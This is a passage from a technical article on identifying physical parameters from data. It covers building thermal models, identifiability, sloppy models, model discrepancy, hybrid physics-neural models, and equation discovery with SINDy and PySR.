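| Outer shell added | 14 | 5517.1 | 5.40 | 3.99 | 18.4 |
| Sensors added | 18 | 5612.4 | 5.38 | 4.32 | 19.6 |
| Sunshine on the shell added | 19 | 5614.6 | 5.28 | 4.36 | 19.3 |

A larger model always fits at least as well as the smaller one inside it, so Bacher and Madsen used a likelihood-ratio test to judge each gain. The test statistic is twice the rise in log-likelihood. If four extra parameters were useless, it would exceed 9.5 only about one time in 20. Adding the heaters gave 2,857. The last addition they kept had one extra parameter and gave 4.4, just above the threshold of 3.8 for that case. Adding a path for heat to flow directly from the indoor air to the outside brought no significant gain, so they stopped there. The statistics they print are all about 1.44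 times what their log-likelihoods imply, as if calculated with base-2 logarithms, but the correct values lead to the same decisions.

The residuals supported much the same conclusion. The one-room model's residuals varied with the heating and the weather, while those of the last three models were close to white noise. The largest remaining errors came when the sun was strong, so Bacher and Madsen recommend working on the solar part next.

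They give no standard errors for the physical parameters, so the only indication of uncertainty is how much the estimates vary between models. The resistance stays between 5.28 and 5.40 °C/kW in all five models, so the building loses about 3.8 kW when it is 20 °C warmer inside than outside. The heat capacity is much less stable. It doubles once the model gives the shell its own temperature, then stays between 3.99 and 4.36 kWh/°C. All five models used the same six days of data and could share the same error, so this spread isn't a confidence interval.

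The values for the smaller parts are harder to believe. In the model with 18 parameters, the "sensors" have a heat capacity of 0.619 kWh/°C, about the same as half a tonne of water, but the real sensors were temperature loggers hanging on small pieces of wood. When the sunshine term was added, the sensors' heat capacity dropped to 0.055 and the heaters' rose from 0.321 to 0.889. Bacher and Madsen accept that these small capacities have no exact physical interpretation. But the heat capacities of the interior, heaters and sensors add up to between 1.03 and 1.08 in all three larger models, so the data seem to determine the total much better than how it is divided among the parts.

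### Seventy-four houses

In *Data-driven estimation of design heating loads for HVAC equipment sizing*, Lee, Pergantis and Kircher (2026) used the one-room equation to work out how large a heating system a house needs. They extended the equation with an unknown constant for the heat from people and appliances, and collected data from 74 US houses.

Their method avoids having to estimate *C*. Most of the households turned the heating down at night. For each night, Lee and colleagues averaged the data from just before the temperature dropped until it had returned to its daytime level. Over such a period the house stores no heat on balance, so the equation reduces to

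average heating power = (average temperature difference)/*R* − other heat

Each night gives one point on a graph, and the slope of the best straight line is 1/*R*. On average, the line explained 89% of the variation in heating power. With hourly averages it explained only 56%, probably because a house can store or release a lot of heat within an hour. Averaging over whole days fitted slightly better than using nights alone, but it roughly doubled the estimate of "other heat", which then included heat from the sun. Using whole days would therefore have given a worse answer for the hours before sunrise, when houses usually need the most heat.

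The fitted line gives the power needed on a very cold "design" night, with a 95% confidence interval. The existing heating systems were on average 2.75 times larger than the estimate. Lee and colleagues also paid professionals to apply Manual J, the American standard for calculating a house's heating needs from its dimensions and materials. Manual J is a white-box method in the engineering sense, and its results were on average 2.26 times the fitted estimates.

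Nobody measured the true heating needs, so the comparison can't prove which method is right. A strong argument for the fitted estimates is that they needed little extrapolation, since the records for 73% of the houses included at least one night as cold as the design night. White-box calculations depend on accurate inputs, and only one of the 16 professionals measured how much air the house leaked. That professional's result was 1.5 times the fitted estimate, which was closer than average, but a single house is weak evidence.

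### Different constants with identical predictions

The heat equation assumes that *P* is the heat that actually reaches the room. Suppose instead that the heater delivers an unknown fraction *e* of its rated power, so that the last term becomes *eP*. A room with *R* = 5, *C* = 4 and *e* = 1 then follows the equation

d*T*/d*t* = (*T*ₐ − *T*)/20 + *P*/4

A room with *R* = 10, *C* = 2 and *e* = 0.5 follows the same equation, because 10 × 2 is also 20 and 0.5/2 is also 1/4. This room has twice the insulation of the other and a heater that wastes half its power, yet their temperatures will be identical in any weather and under any heating schedule. As with the electric motor, the data can determine only combinations of the parameters, here *R* × *C* and *e*/*C*.

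This is a failure of structural identifiability, meaning that even perfect, unlimited data would not determine a single value for each parameter. Identifiability depends on the equations and on which quantities people measure, so more readings of the same kind can't help. Measuring something else, such as the heater's actual output, can solve the problem, as can using a heater whose efficiency is known. An electric resistance heater turns all its electricity into heat, which is one reason FlexHouse was a good test building.

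Researchers who work with smart thermostats regularly run into this problem. A popular manufacturer's data-sharing programme records how long each heating system runs but not how powerful it is. Lee and colleagues explain that studies using these records typically estimate combinations, such as *R* times the heater's capacity. To separate the two, Lee and colleagues asked each household for a photograph of the heater's nameplate, which was among the hardest data to collect. If a nameplate overstates the heater's output by 20%, the estimate of the house's heating needs will also be 20% too high.

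The oversizing factor of 2.75 doesn't have this weakness, because the heater's size and the estimated need are both proportional to the number on the nameplate, and that number cancels when one is divided by the other. The factor depends only on the share of time the heater has to run on a design night, and the thermostat records running time directly. A combination of parameters can therefore be trustworthy, and sufficient for a decision, even when the separate parameters are not.

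*A step towards digital operations* (2023) models ultra-low-temperature freezers from temperature readings alone, with no measurement of heat. Multiplying every heat capacity and heat flow by ten and dividing every resistance by ten would leave the temperatures unchanged, and the paper acknowledges that some of its estimates may lack absolute physical meaning.

### Data that are too weak

Even when a model's equations would allow a unique set of parameter values, the available data may be too few, too noisy or too unvaried to determine them. The parameters then lack practical identifiability.

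Suppose the original room has a fully efficient 2 kW heater and starts at the outdoor temperature. After two hours it has warmed by 0.95 °C. With *R* at 10 instead of 5, it would have warmed by 0.98 °C, and with perfect insulation by 1.00 °C. These differences are too small to detect with a thermometer accurate to 0.1 °C. After 60 hours, the first room would be 9.5 °C above the outdoor temperature and the second 15.5 °C, a difference almost any thermometer could detect. If the heater has instead been running steadily for weeks in constant weather, we can work out *R* from the temperature, but not *C*, because the room is no longer storing additional heat.

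The usual check is a profile likelihood. To profile *R*, the modeller fixes it at one value, refits all the other parameters, and notes the best likelihood. Repeating this over a range of values gives a curve. The values of *R* at which the log-likelihood is within 1.92 of its maximum form an approximate 95% confidence interval. *Parameter identifiability in PDE models of fluorescence recovery after photobleaching* (2023) shows how to read the curve:

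- If it is flat, the parameter is structurally non-identifiable, like *R* in the room with an unknown heater efficiency.
- If it never falls far enough on one or both sides, the parameter is practically non-identifiable. After only two hours of heating, the profile of *R* would fall at very low values, since a room with *R* = 0.4 could never get more than 0.8 °C warmer than outside. Towards high values it would stay almost level.
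- If it falls quickly on both sides, the data determine the parameter well.

A flat profile can also help with the repair. *Determining Structurally Identifiable Parameter Combinations Using Subset Profiling* (2013) recommends watching how the other parameters change during the refits. In the room with the unknown heater, *C* and *e* would both halve each time *R* doubled, which shows that only *RC* and *e*/*C* affect the fit.

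Better experiments can turn a practically non-identifiable parameter into an identifiable one. A thermostat turns up the heating when it is cold outside, so the effects of heating and weather are hard to tell apart in ordinary records. The pseudo-random switching of the heating at FlexHouse separated them, and Bacher and Madsen timed the switching to cover the time constants they expected the building to have.

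The weather during an experiment also affects what a model can learn. In *Characterizing Thermal Performance of Buildings Using Dynamic Model Identification* (2013), Bauwens and Roels simulated the same heating experiment on a small insulated box in January and in July. Adding solar heat to medium-sized models made no significant difference in January (*p* = 0.475) but a very large one in July. The January models fitted their own data more closely. But when Bauwens and Roels used each set of models to predict the other season, the larger July models did better, because the winter sun had been too weak for the January models to learn its effect.

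They also point out that an experiment measures only the heat capacity that it charges and discharges. A short burst of heating warms the air and the surface of the walls, while a long one reaches deeper into them. Two careful experiments may therefore give different values of *C* for the same building without either being wrong.

### Sloppy models

A model of a building needs only a handful of parameters, but a model of the chemistry inside a cell may have dozens or hundreds. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, examined 17 such cell models, which had from about ten to more than 200 parameters. They calculated how much each model's predictions change when its parameters change by small percentages, alone or in combination.

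Some combinations are "stiff", so a slight change in them alters the predictions a lot. Others are "sloppy" and can change enormously with little effect. For the room with two hours of data, *C* is stiff and *R* is sloppy. In all 17 biological models, the combinations were spread fairly evenly from very stiff to very sloppy, with no clear gap between the two. In 16 of them, the sloppiest combination could change over 1,000 times as much as the stiffest for the same effect on the predictions.

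Their main example is a model with 48 parameters that describes how rat cells respond to growth factors. An earlier team had fitted it to 68 data points from 14 experiments. After the fit, the upper end of every parameter's 95% confidence interval was still more than 50 times the lower end. Yet the model's predictions about new experiments were precise, and some proved correct. The fit had tightly constrained the stiff combinations of parameters, and the predictions depended on little else.

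Gutenkunst and colleagues tested whether measuring each parameter directly would work better, using one of the model's predictions, which involves 24 of the parameters. Matching the precision of the fit would require measuring all 24 to within 25%. If any one of about 18 of these parameters were uncertain by a factor of 1,000, the prediction would be practically useless, even with the other 23 measured that precisely. They conclude that modellers should concentrate on the quality of their predictions rather than on their parameter values.

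That advice is sensible for someone who wants predictions, but it gives up on physical parameters. Other researchers doubted that this was necessary. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) report in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* that a team led by Apgar searched more than 160,000 possible experiments on the same 48-parameter model and found five that together should determine every parameter to within 10%. Each of the five leaves different combinations of parameters undetermined. So a sloppy model can still have identifiable parameters if the experiments are good enough.

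White and colleagues then asked what would happen if the model's equations were slightly wrong. They built a more detailed version with 70 parameters and used it in place of real cells to simulate the five experiments. The 48-parameter model had matched the original experiments well, but it couldn't fit the new data. With 7,000 data points, the total squared error should have been around 7,000 in units of the measurement noise, but it was never below 96,000. The parameters were still nominally known to within about 40%. But once White and colleagues allowed for the misfit, the uncertainty covered almost the whole range of possible outcomes, and the model no longer predicted anything useful.

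They found a milder version of this with real data on how irradiated cells repair their DNA. Across the original 19 experiments, they estimated the error from the model's equations at 0.76 times the measurement noise. When they added experiments designed to estimate the parameters more precisely, bringing the total to 35, their estimate of this error rose to 2.0 times the noise. Experiments that expose a parameter's effect can also expose effects that the modeller left out, so estimating parameters precisely requires more accurate equations than making good predictions in familiar conditions.

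### When the equation is wrong

Every theory leaves something out, so there is always some model discrepancy. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, use a deliberately simple case to show how it affects parameter estimates. A machine turns effort *x* into work *y*, and in theory *y* = *βx*. The parameter *β* is the machine's efficiency before friction, and its true value is 0.65. In reality, friction takes a larger share as effort increases, and the work is 0.65*x*/(1 + 0.05*x*).

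*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) reports the results of fitting the straight line anyway. With 11 measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4, the estimate of *β* was 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029, which put it three standard deviations from the true value. With 91 measurements, the estimate was 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012, more than six standard deviations from the true value. Unlimited data would give exactly 0.565. More data reduce the random error but not the bias, so the analyst becomes increasingly certain of a wrong value. The estimate also depends on the range of efforts measured. With 91 measurements at efforts between 2 and 6, where friction is stronger, it was 0.528.

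A profile likelihood wouldn't reveal this, since the curve would be narrow and closed on both sides. Residuals might, but O'Hagan notes that even in this simple case it takes a lot of data to see that the true relationship is curved. Comparing estimates from different ranges of effort would be a better check, because a real constant shouldn't depend on the range used to estimate it.

The same thing happens with heat. *Evaluation of the reliability of building energy performance models for parameter estimation* (2019) proves that a wall material's heat capacity is identifiable in a simple resistance-and-capacity model, and then estimates it for five materials. The estimate for one of them was wrong by almost 50%, even though its standard deviation was small. FlexHouse may be another example. The one-room model gave it a heat capacity of 2.07 kWh/°C, about half the later figure, though here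 the residuals clearly showed a problem.

A model's outputs can closely match a real system's even when the model's structure is wrong. Darii, Garcia-Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Gray-Box Identification Methodology for Voltage Source Converters*, estimate the control settings of power converters, the devices that connect wind farms and solar plants to the grid. Manufacturers keep the designs secret, so grid engineers guess the structure and fit its settings by least squares. This recovers the true settings if the guess is right, but a wrong guess can still give perfectly overlapping outputs and reasonable-looking settings, even though the model and the real converter respond differently to disturbances at some frequencies. Darii and colleagues therefore compare the responses across a range of frequencies as a separate test.

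One remedy is to put the discrepancy into the model:

measurement = *βx* + *δ*(*x*) + noise

Here *δ*(*x*) is an unknown smooth curve for whatever the theory leaves out. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan describe it with a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to whole curves. Predictions within the range of the data then become accurate and improve with more measurements. The estimate of *β* becomes much less certain, as it should, but O'Hagan's graphs show that it can still miss the true value. This is another failure of identifiability, because for any value of *β*, some curve *δ* makes up the difference exactly. We therefore can't tell from the data alone how much of the fit comes from the theory and how much from the correction.

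To separate them, the modeller has to know something about the error. In the machine, friction should cause no loss at zero effort and a greater loss as the effort grows. When Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan required *δ* to start at zero with no slope and then decrease, they recovered the true efficiency. Their example is favourable because it is easy to guess how friction behaves. If nobody knows what the theory has left out, the modeller may have no such condition to impose.

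Predicting beyond the range of the data is harder still, because it requires knowing how the discrepancy behaves where nobody has measured it. Yet engineers often want physical parameters in order to make such predictions. *Comparing Building Thermal Dynamics Models and Estimation Methods for Grid-Edge Applications* (2025) tested several grey-box models of buildings and found that all performed poorly when the heating or cooling could follow an arbitrary control policy.

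The modeller can instead try to improve the equation, either by adding parts by hand, as Bacher and Madsen did, or by having a computer search for a better formula. The modeller can also have a neural network learn *δ*, but a network flexible enough to correct any error in the theory can just as easily correct for a wrong value of *β*.

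## What happens when a neural network fills in the missing physics?

A hybrid model combines equations from theory with a neural network that models whatever they leave out. It often predicts better than the equations or a network alone. The hard part is preventing the network from also fitting effects that the equations should explain. If it does, the equations' parameters lose their physical meaning.

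### From bioreactors to neural differential equations

Psichogios and Ungar described an early hybrid model of a bioreactor, a tank in which microbes feed on a nutrient, in 1992. Conservation of mass gives reliable equations for the amounts of microbes and nutrient, but the equations need the microbes' growth rate, which is hard to derive from theory. A neural network estimated the growth rate from the conditions in the tank, and the equations used that estimate to calculate how the two amounts changed.

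Many later hybrids add the network's output to the equation instead. For the heated room, this gives

d*T*/d*t* = (*T*ₐ − *T*)/(*RC*) + *P*/*C* + *g*(*T*, *T*ₐ, *P*, time of day)

where *g* is a neural network that might learn about sunshine or draughts. Researchers now usually train such models as neural differential equations, a technique that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018 for networks without any physics:

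1. The computer starts from a measured temperature and uses the equation to calculate how fast the temperature is changing.
2. A numerical solver takes a small step forward in time and repeats the calculation, which gradually produces a simulated temperature curve.
3. The difference between this curve and the measurements is the loss.
4. The computer works out how a slight change in *R*, *C* or any of the network's weights would alter the loss, and adjusts them all together.

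Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* that researchers in the 1990s had already recognized the difficulty of dividing the work between the equations and the network, but did not solve it.

### Why the parameter can lose its meaning

Suppose the room's true resistance is 5 °C/kW, its heat capacity is 4 kWh/°C, and the heat equation is complete, so the network has nothing to add. The walls then change the temperature by 0.05 × (*T*ₐ − *T*) degrees an hour. If someone sets *R* to 10, the equation supplies only 0.025 × (*T*ₐ − *T*), but the network can learn to supply the other 0.025 × (*T*ₐ − *T*). Every prediction then stays the same because the sum hasn't changed. The network can compensate for any other value of *R* in the same way.

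Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, expresses the problem with the profile loss:

*J*(*θ*) = min over *φ* of *L*(*θ*, *φ*)

Here *θ* stands for the physical parameters, *φ* for the network's weights and *L* for the prediction loss. As with a profile likelihood, we fix *θ* at one value and refit everything else, in this case by retraining the network. If the network is flexible enough, *J* is about equally low for every value of *θ*, so we can't tell from the data which value is right. This can happen even when *θ* would be perfectly identifiable without the network.

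The loss of meaning matters when someone uses the parameter. Suppose training ended at *R* = 10 and the owner wants to know what doubling the insulation would do. Doubling *R* in the model halves the equation's share of the heat loss, from 0.025 to 0.0125, but the network still adds its 0.025. The model therefore predicts that heat loss will fall by a quarter, when it would really fall by half. No test on data from the existing house would reveal this error.

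A hybrid model therefore needs some further rule for choosing among fits that predict equally well.

### Keeping the network's output small

Yin and colleagues propose the most direct rule. Among all the combinations of equation and network that reproduce the data, their method looks for the one with the smallest network output:

minimise ‖*g*‖, subject to the equation plus *g* matching the data

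The norm ‖*g*‖ measures the typical size of the network's output over the training data. In the example above, it is zero at *R* = 5 and positive at every other value, so the ambiguity disappears. Since no real network matches the data exactly, the computer minimises ‖*g*‖ + *λ* × (fitting error) and raises *λ* while errors remain.

Yin and colleagues prove that this problem has exactly one solution under fairly mild conditions. It consists of the physical equation that comes closest to the true behaviour and a network that makes up the difference. But the closest equation needn't have the true parameters. For the machine whose efficiency is 0.65 before friction, choosing *β* to minimise the network's contribution is the same as fitting the best straight line. We would again get 0.565, however much data we had.

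The error in the estimate depends on how much the missing effect resembles the known one. In a swinging pendulum, gravity's pull depends on the angle, and friction depends on the speed. The pendulum moves fastest at the bottom of its swing and stops briefly where the angle is greatest, so over whole swings the two effects are nearly uncorrelated. Changing the strength of gravity in the equation would hardly reduce what the network has to learn about friction, so the penalty should leave the estimate of the pendulum's frequency close to its true value.

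Yin and colleagues simulated three systems with known parameters and gave each hybrid an equation with something missing.

| System | Missing from the equation | Parameter error, equation alone | Parameter error, hybrid with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two chemicals that react and spread | The reactions | 67.6% | 2.3% |
| Damped wave | The damping | 10.4% | 0.3% |
| Damped pendulum | The friction | 13.2% | 4.0% |

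These gains are larger than the machine example would suggest, probably because an incomplete equation drifts away from the data when a solver runs it forward, and distorted parameters can offset some of the drift. A network that supplies the missing effect prevents the drift, so the parameters don't have to be distorted to compensate for it.

For the two chemicals, most of the improvement came from adding a network rather than from the penalty, since a hybrid trained without the penalty had a parameter error of 6.4%. That hybrid could in principle have ended up with almost any parameter value, but training moves in small steps from a starting point, and it may have stopped at a good fit before the parameters became badly wrong.

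The size of the network's output also gauges how much the theory leaves out. For the chemicals, the output's squared norm was 67 when the equations omitted the reactions and almost zero when Yin and colleagues supplied the complete equations.

### Comparing the model with a physics-only version

The network's contribution is easy to measure when its output is added to the equation, but in other hybrids the network may transform the equation's solution, for instance by turning a pendulum's angle into a picture of the pendulum. To cover both cases, *Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling* (Takeishi and Kalousis, 2021) penalises the gap between the full model and a version with the network switched off or replaced by something very simple. When the network's output is added to the equation, the main part of this penalty is the same as Yin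 and colleagues' rule.

One model that fills in missing physics is a variational autoencoder tested on 2,500 simulated pendulums, each with its own frequency, friction and driving force. Its encoder compresses each recording into a few numbers, one of which stands for the pendulum's frequency, and its decoder rebuilds the recording from them. The decoder puts the frequency into the equation for a pendulum with no friction or driving force. One neural network adds the missing forces, and another adjusts the solution.

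The gap penalty may not be enough, because the encoder could still produce meaningless frequencies that keep the gap fairly small. Takeishi and Kalousis therefore also train the encoder on simulated physics. They draw frequencies at random, simulate frictionless pendulums with them, and train the encoder to recover the frequencies. Real recordings include friction and driving forces, so an earlier stage of the encoder learns to convert each one into its frictionless counterpart.

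| Model | Reconstruction error | Frequency error |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.438 | – |
| Physics alone | 1.55 | 0.232 |
| Network and physics | 0.370 | 1.04 |
| Network and physics, with all the extra training terms | 0.363 | 0.229 |
| The same, without the gap penalty | 0.396 | 0.889 |
| The same, without training on simulated physics | 0.381 | 0.276 |

In the third row, adding networks to the physics cut the reconstruction error by three-quarters but made the frequency error more than four times as large. One of the test pendulums had a frequency of about 2.15, so an average error of 1.04 makes the estimates close to useless. Judged by its reconstructions alone, this model would seem nearly as good as the one in the fourth row.

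The extra terms corrected the frequency estimate, but made it no more accurate than the physics-only model's. The difference between 0.229 and 0.232 is far smaller than the variation between training runs. A second test, on a substance that spreads out while a current carries it along, had much the same result. The full method is still valuable because it combined the accuracy of the physics-only model's parameter with that of the hybrid's predictions. Its pendulum curves also stayed accurate beyond the time span of the training data, and when Takeishi and Kalousis changed the frequency by hand, its curves matched the true ones better than the curves from the hybrid without the extra terms.

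The gap penalty accounted for most of the improvement in the pendulum model. In the second test, removing any one of the extra terms made the parameter error at least four times as large, so the gap penalty may not always be enough.

A related idea is to change the physics simulations as little as possible. In *Hybrid Generative Modeling for Incomplete Physics*, Singh, Falkiewicz and Kalousis (2025) train a hybrid to convert simulated curves into realistic ones, without knowing which simulated curve matches which real one. They use optimal transport, a mathematical theory of how to turn one distribution into another with the least total change. On a pendulum task, the hybrid's error was 0.010, compared with 0.089 for a network without physics. But on two other systems, a hybrid trained by a more conventional method did slightly better, which suggests that the built-in physics mattered more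 than the transport. The method also takes the parameters as given, so it can't estimate them from an observation.

### Looking for flat minima

Both penalties need a sensible measure of the network's contribution, and someone has to devise one for each new design. Takeishi's 2026 method avoids this by using the network's weights instead. It assumes that when a physical parameter is wrong, the network has to learn a complicated function, so only a very precise setting of the weights works and the loss rises steeply around it. When the parameter is good, the function is simpler, and many nearby settings should work almost as well, forming a region called a flat minimum.

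Takeishi derives the method from a score that improves on the profile loss:

score(*θ*) = *J*(*θ*) − log *V*(*θ*)

*V*(*θ*) is roughly the share of all plausible weight settings that fit nearly as well as the best one. When *J* is flat, the parameter value with the largest *V* has the lowest score. Calculating *V* for a large network is impractical, so the computer instead minimises the worst loss within a small distance *ρ* of the current weights. At each step, it finds the small change in the weights that would raise the loss most, calculates how to adjust the model from that changed position, and applies the adjustment to the original weights.

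The computer shifts only the weights in this search, not the physical parameters, because a loss that is flat in those parameters is the problem the method is meant to solve. When Takeishi shifted the parameters too, the error in a pendulum's frequency was ten times as large.

Takeishi compared the method with plain training and with the earlier penalties on six tasks. The table shows four of them, with errors averaged over five runs. The penalty is on the network's output in the first two rows and on the gap to a physics-only version in the others.

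| Task | Parameter error: plain | Penalty | Flat minima | Prediction error: plain | Penalty | Flat minima |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, from angles | 0.0199 | 0.0004 | 0.0037 | 0.091 | 0.431 | 0.082 |
| Reacting chemicals | 0.00093 | 0.00013 | 0.00028 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Pendulum, from images | 0.122 | 0.117 | 0.050 | 9.07 | 8.98 | 9.59 |
| Wind tunnel | 0.696 | 0.044 | 0.019 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 50.9 |

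The wind tunnel is a real laboratory device. The hybrid predicts the air pressure inside it from the loads on two fans and the position of a hatch, but its equations leave out the hatch. Looking for flat minima reduced the parameter error from 0.696 to 0.019 and slightly improved the predictions. The gap penalty gave most of the same reduction. Nobody knows the parameter's true value, so these errors are distances from a value the tunnel's builders suggested.

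In the first pendulum task, the penalty gave by far the most accurate frequency estimate but also by far the worst predictions, with an error almost five times that of plain training. The network was meant to supply the friction, and a strong penalty on its output probably prevented that. This may not be a fair test of Yin and colleagues' method, because Takeishi gave the penalty a fixed weight, while their method keeps raising the weight on the fitting error until the model matches the data. One could also fix the frequency at its estimate and then retrain the network without the penalty.

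The fifth task was a Duffing oscillator, whose restoring force includes a term proportional to the cube of the displacement. The physical equation had only the term proportional to the displacement itself. The parameter error was 0.187 with the output penalty and 0.013 with flat minima. Takeishi doesn't explain why the penalty failed, but one would expect this if the penalty works best when the missing effect is unrelated to the known one. The displacement and its cube always have the same sign, so changing the strength of the proportional term can compensate for much of the missing cubic term.

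The sixth task was to predict images from a real tunnel containing lamps and polarising filters. The data can't determine the overall scale of the nine parameters, so Takeishi compared only their proportions with a reference, using a measure where 1 is a perfect match. Plain training scored 0.76, while training for flat minima scored 0.98 but gave somewhat worse predictions.

No method was best on every problem. Penalising large weights, which earlier researchers had found ineffective, gave the best parameter estimates for the reacting chemicals but did not improve them for the wind tunnel. It would also be hard to pick the right method without knowing the true parameters. For the chemicals, plain training and both kinds of penalty all had a prediction error of 1.11, although their parameter errors differed by a factor of up to 13.

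Takeishi warns that neither flat minima nor the earlier methods necessarily find the correct value. The score identifies the true parameter only if wrong values reduce the margin for error more than they improve the fit. The theory doesn't establish when that is true, and sometimes it can't be. For example, if a window in the room is always open, heat escapes through it in proportion to the temperature difference, just as it does through the walls. The simplest explanation of the data is then a single, lower resistance with no contribution from the network, and all three remedies would favour it. That resistance describes the whole room, so it is too low for the walls. Takeishi argues that there is often no single correct value, because it depends on what the modeller believes about the process that produced the data.

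Measuring the physical part directly would make it easier to separate from the network's part. Takeishi mentions methods that use a small amount of data on the output of the physical equations alone. In the room, a sensor on the wall that records how much heat passes through it would provide such data. If the network took over the wall's share, the model's heat flow through the wall would no longer match the sensor's readings.

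### Training without a solver

Running a solver thousands of times makes training slow and sometimes unstable. In *Variational Grey-Box Dynamics Matching*, Singh, Lavda and colleagues (2026) avoid this during training by fitting the equation and network together to match how fast the system moved between neighbouring measurements. They need the solver only for forecasts. An encoder also estimates two sets of hidden numbers from each stretch of data. One set represents the physical parameters, and the other represents randomness, so the model can give several possible futures for the same starting point.

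Singh and colleagues compared their method with Takeishi and Kalousis's 2021 method on four simulated systems, using forecasts three or four times as long as those in training. The new method's error was about a third lower on a pendulum and almost two-thirds lower on a chaotic system, but on reacting chemicals the difference was too small to matter. It estimated the parameters about as well as the older method, without that method's careful tuning of penalties.

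However, the new method doesn't directly limit the network's output, so the argument about the profile loss still applies. As evidence that their estimates are robust, Singh and colleagues show that the estimates typically vary by 5% or less between stretches of the same recording. But the estimates would also be steady, and could be wrong, if the network always compensated in the same way. Yin and colleagues found that comparing rates requires closely spaced measurements and is often unstable, and they got better forecasts by running a solver.

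Singh and colleagues also tested their method on real weather records, where it forecast as well as or better than an earlier hybrid that uses a solver. That version of the model has no hidden physical parameters, so the test can't show whether the method would recover such parameters from real data.

### A racing car

*Scalable Identification of Physics-Based and Neural Dynamics from Partial Measurements* (Zhou and Köhler, 2026) applies a hybrid model to data from a full-size autonomous racing car. The data include the car's forward speed and turning rate but not its sideways speed, which the model has to infer. A standard set of equations with 16 physical parameters describes the tyres and drivetrain, and a small network adds a correction to the tyre forces.

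The correction reduced the error in predicting the next measurement by about 31% on data not used for training. A network with no built-in physics had more than ten times the hybrid's error, so the equations clearly helped. But the training included no penalty on the network's output, and nobody knows the real car's true parameters. Zhou and Köhler write that the hybrid remains physically interpretable, but they checked the parameters only in a simulation, with complete equations and no network. The average parameter error there was 7.5%, which is weak evidence of how accurate the parameters are when a network can compensate for errors in them.

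A rival method predicted the real car slightly better than the hybrid and trained in four minutes instead of almost 24 hours. Its network produces new values of the physical parameters at every moment, much as Psichogios and Ungar's network produced growth rates. In the simulation, where the true parameters were constant, this method started within 5% of them and ended up off by 162% on average, even though its predictions were fairly accurate. Zhou and Köhler suggest that it did well on the real car because the car's parameters change over time. That is possible, but varying the parameters can also compensate for other effects that the equations leave out, and the prediction error would fall in either case.

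## Can a readable equation be learned from data?

The physical models so far all started from a known equation. If nobody knows the equation, a computer can search for one. One common method, sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), picks terms from a prepared list. Another, symbolic regression, builds formulas from smaller pieces. *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data* (Pan and Bölcskei, 2026) classes both as white-box modelling, which fits the machine-learning sense of the term. By the engineers' strict definition, the two methods are nearly the opposite, because both the form of the equation and its numbers come from data.

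### Picking terms from a list

Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, introduced SINDy. They assume that only a few terms determine how fast a system changes, as in most equations of physics. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the system repeatedly and estimate its rate of change at each moment.
2. Draw up a library of candidate terms and calculate the value of each one at each moment.
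3. Use least squares to fit the rates as a weighted sum of all the terms.
4. Set every coefficient smaller than a cut-off to zero, refit the terms that remain, and repeat until no more drop out.

Suppose a quantity *x* follows d*x*/d*t* = −0.5*x*, and the library of candidate terms contains 1, *x* and *x*². We have the rate of change at *x* = 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. With exact rates, fitting all three terms gives coefficients of 0, −0.5 and 0. If the five rates are off by 0.03, −0.02, −0.04, 0.01 and 0.02, the same fit gives 0.09 − 0.66*x* + 0.05*x*². Dropping terms with coefficients smaller than 0.1 in size removes the constant and *x*², and refitting *x* alone gives a coefficient of −0.50.

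With errors three times as large, the first fit is 0.28 − 0.98*x* + 0.16*x*². All three coefficients are now above the cut-off, so the algorithm stops. This equation fits the five points better than the true one, but at *x* = 6 it predicts that *x* will grow when it should be falling fast. A cut-off of 0.3 would give the right answer here, but it would also delete any genuine term with a smaller coefficient. Brunton and colleagues suggest testing several cut-offs on data held back from the fit and looking for the point beyond which extra terms add little accuracy.

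Errors this large are easy to get, because people usually measure *x* itself and estimate the rate from the readings just before and after. If the readings come every 0.1 seconds and each may be off by 0.01, the rate may be off by 0.02/0.2, or 0.1. Measuring ten times as often raises the possible error to 1.0. Measuring once a second lowers it to 0.01, but the curve bends so much between readings that the coefficient comes out as −0.52 even without noise.

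Brunton and colleagues smooth the estimated rates before fitting. *A toolkit for data-driven discovery of governing equations in high-noise regimes* (2021) describes another remedy, comparing changes over whole intervals. In the example, the fall in *x* over any period should equal half the area under its curve. Calculating that area involves adding up many readings, which averages out their errors.

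In the original tests, SINDy did well on simulated data. The Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere, has three equations with seven terms in total. SINDy had more than 50 candidate terms for each equation. It picked out all seven correct terms and estimated their coefficients to within 0.03%. On a noisier problem it found the right terms, but some coefficients were off by almost 8%.

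However, SINDy can only choose terms from its library. If the true law contains *x*/(1 + *x*) and the library has only powers of *x*, SINDy can only approximate it with a long polynomial. *LLM-PDESR* (2026) tested a version of SINDy on five newly invented equations for processes that vary in space and time. That version produced polynomials with dozens of terms and never found the true structure.

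### Evolving a formula

Symbolic regression needs only a list of allowed operations, such as addition and square roots. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, an open-source program that searches for formulas by imitating evolution. PySR stores each formula as a tree. For 3.2 + *x*, the plus sign is the trunk, and 3.2 and *x* are the branches, so the formula has a size of 3.

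By default, the program starts with 40 separate populations of 1,000 small random formulas. It repeatedly draws a few formulas from a population and compares how well they fit the data. It usually copies the best one and randomly changes the copy. A mutation might turn a plus sign into a multiplication sign, while a crossover swaps branches between two good formulas. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population rather than the worst, which helps prevent variants of one early good formula from filling the population.

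After many such rounds, the program simplifies the formulas and adjusts their constants with an ordinary fitting method. It doesn't simplify at every step because useful formulas sometimes develop from pointless ones. For example, *x*·*x* − *x*·*x* equals zero, but one mutation can turn it into *x*·*x* − *x*·*y*. The program also occasionally moves good formulas between populations.

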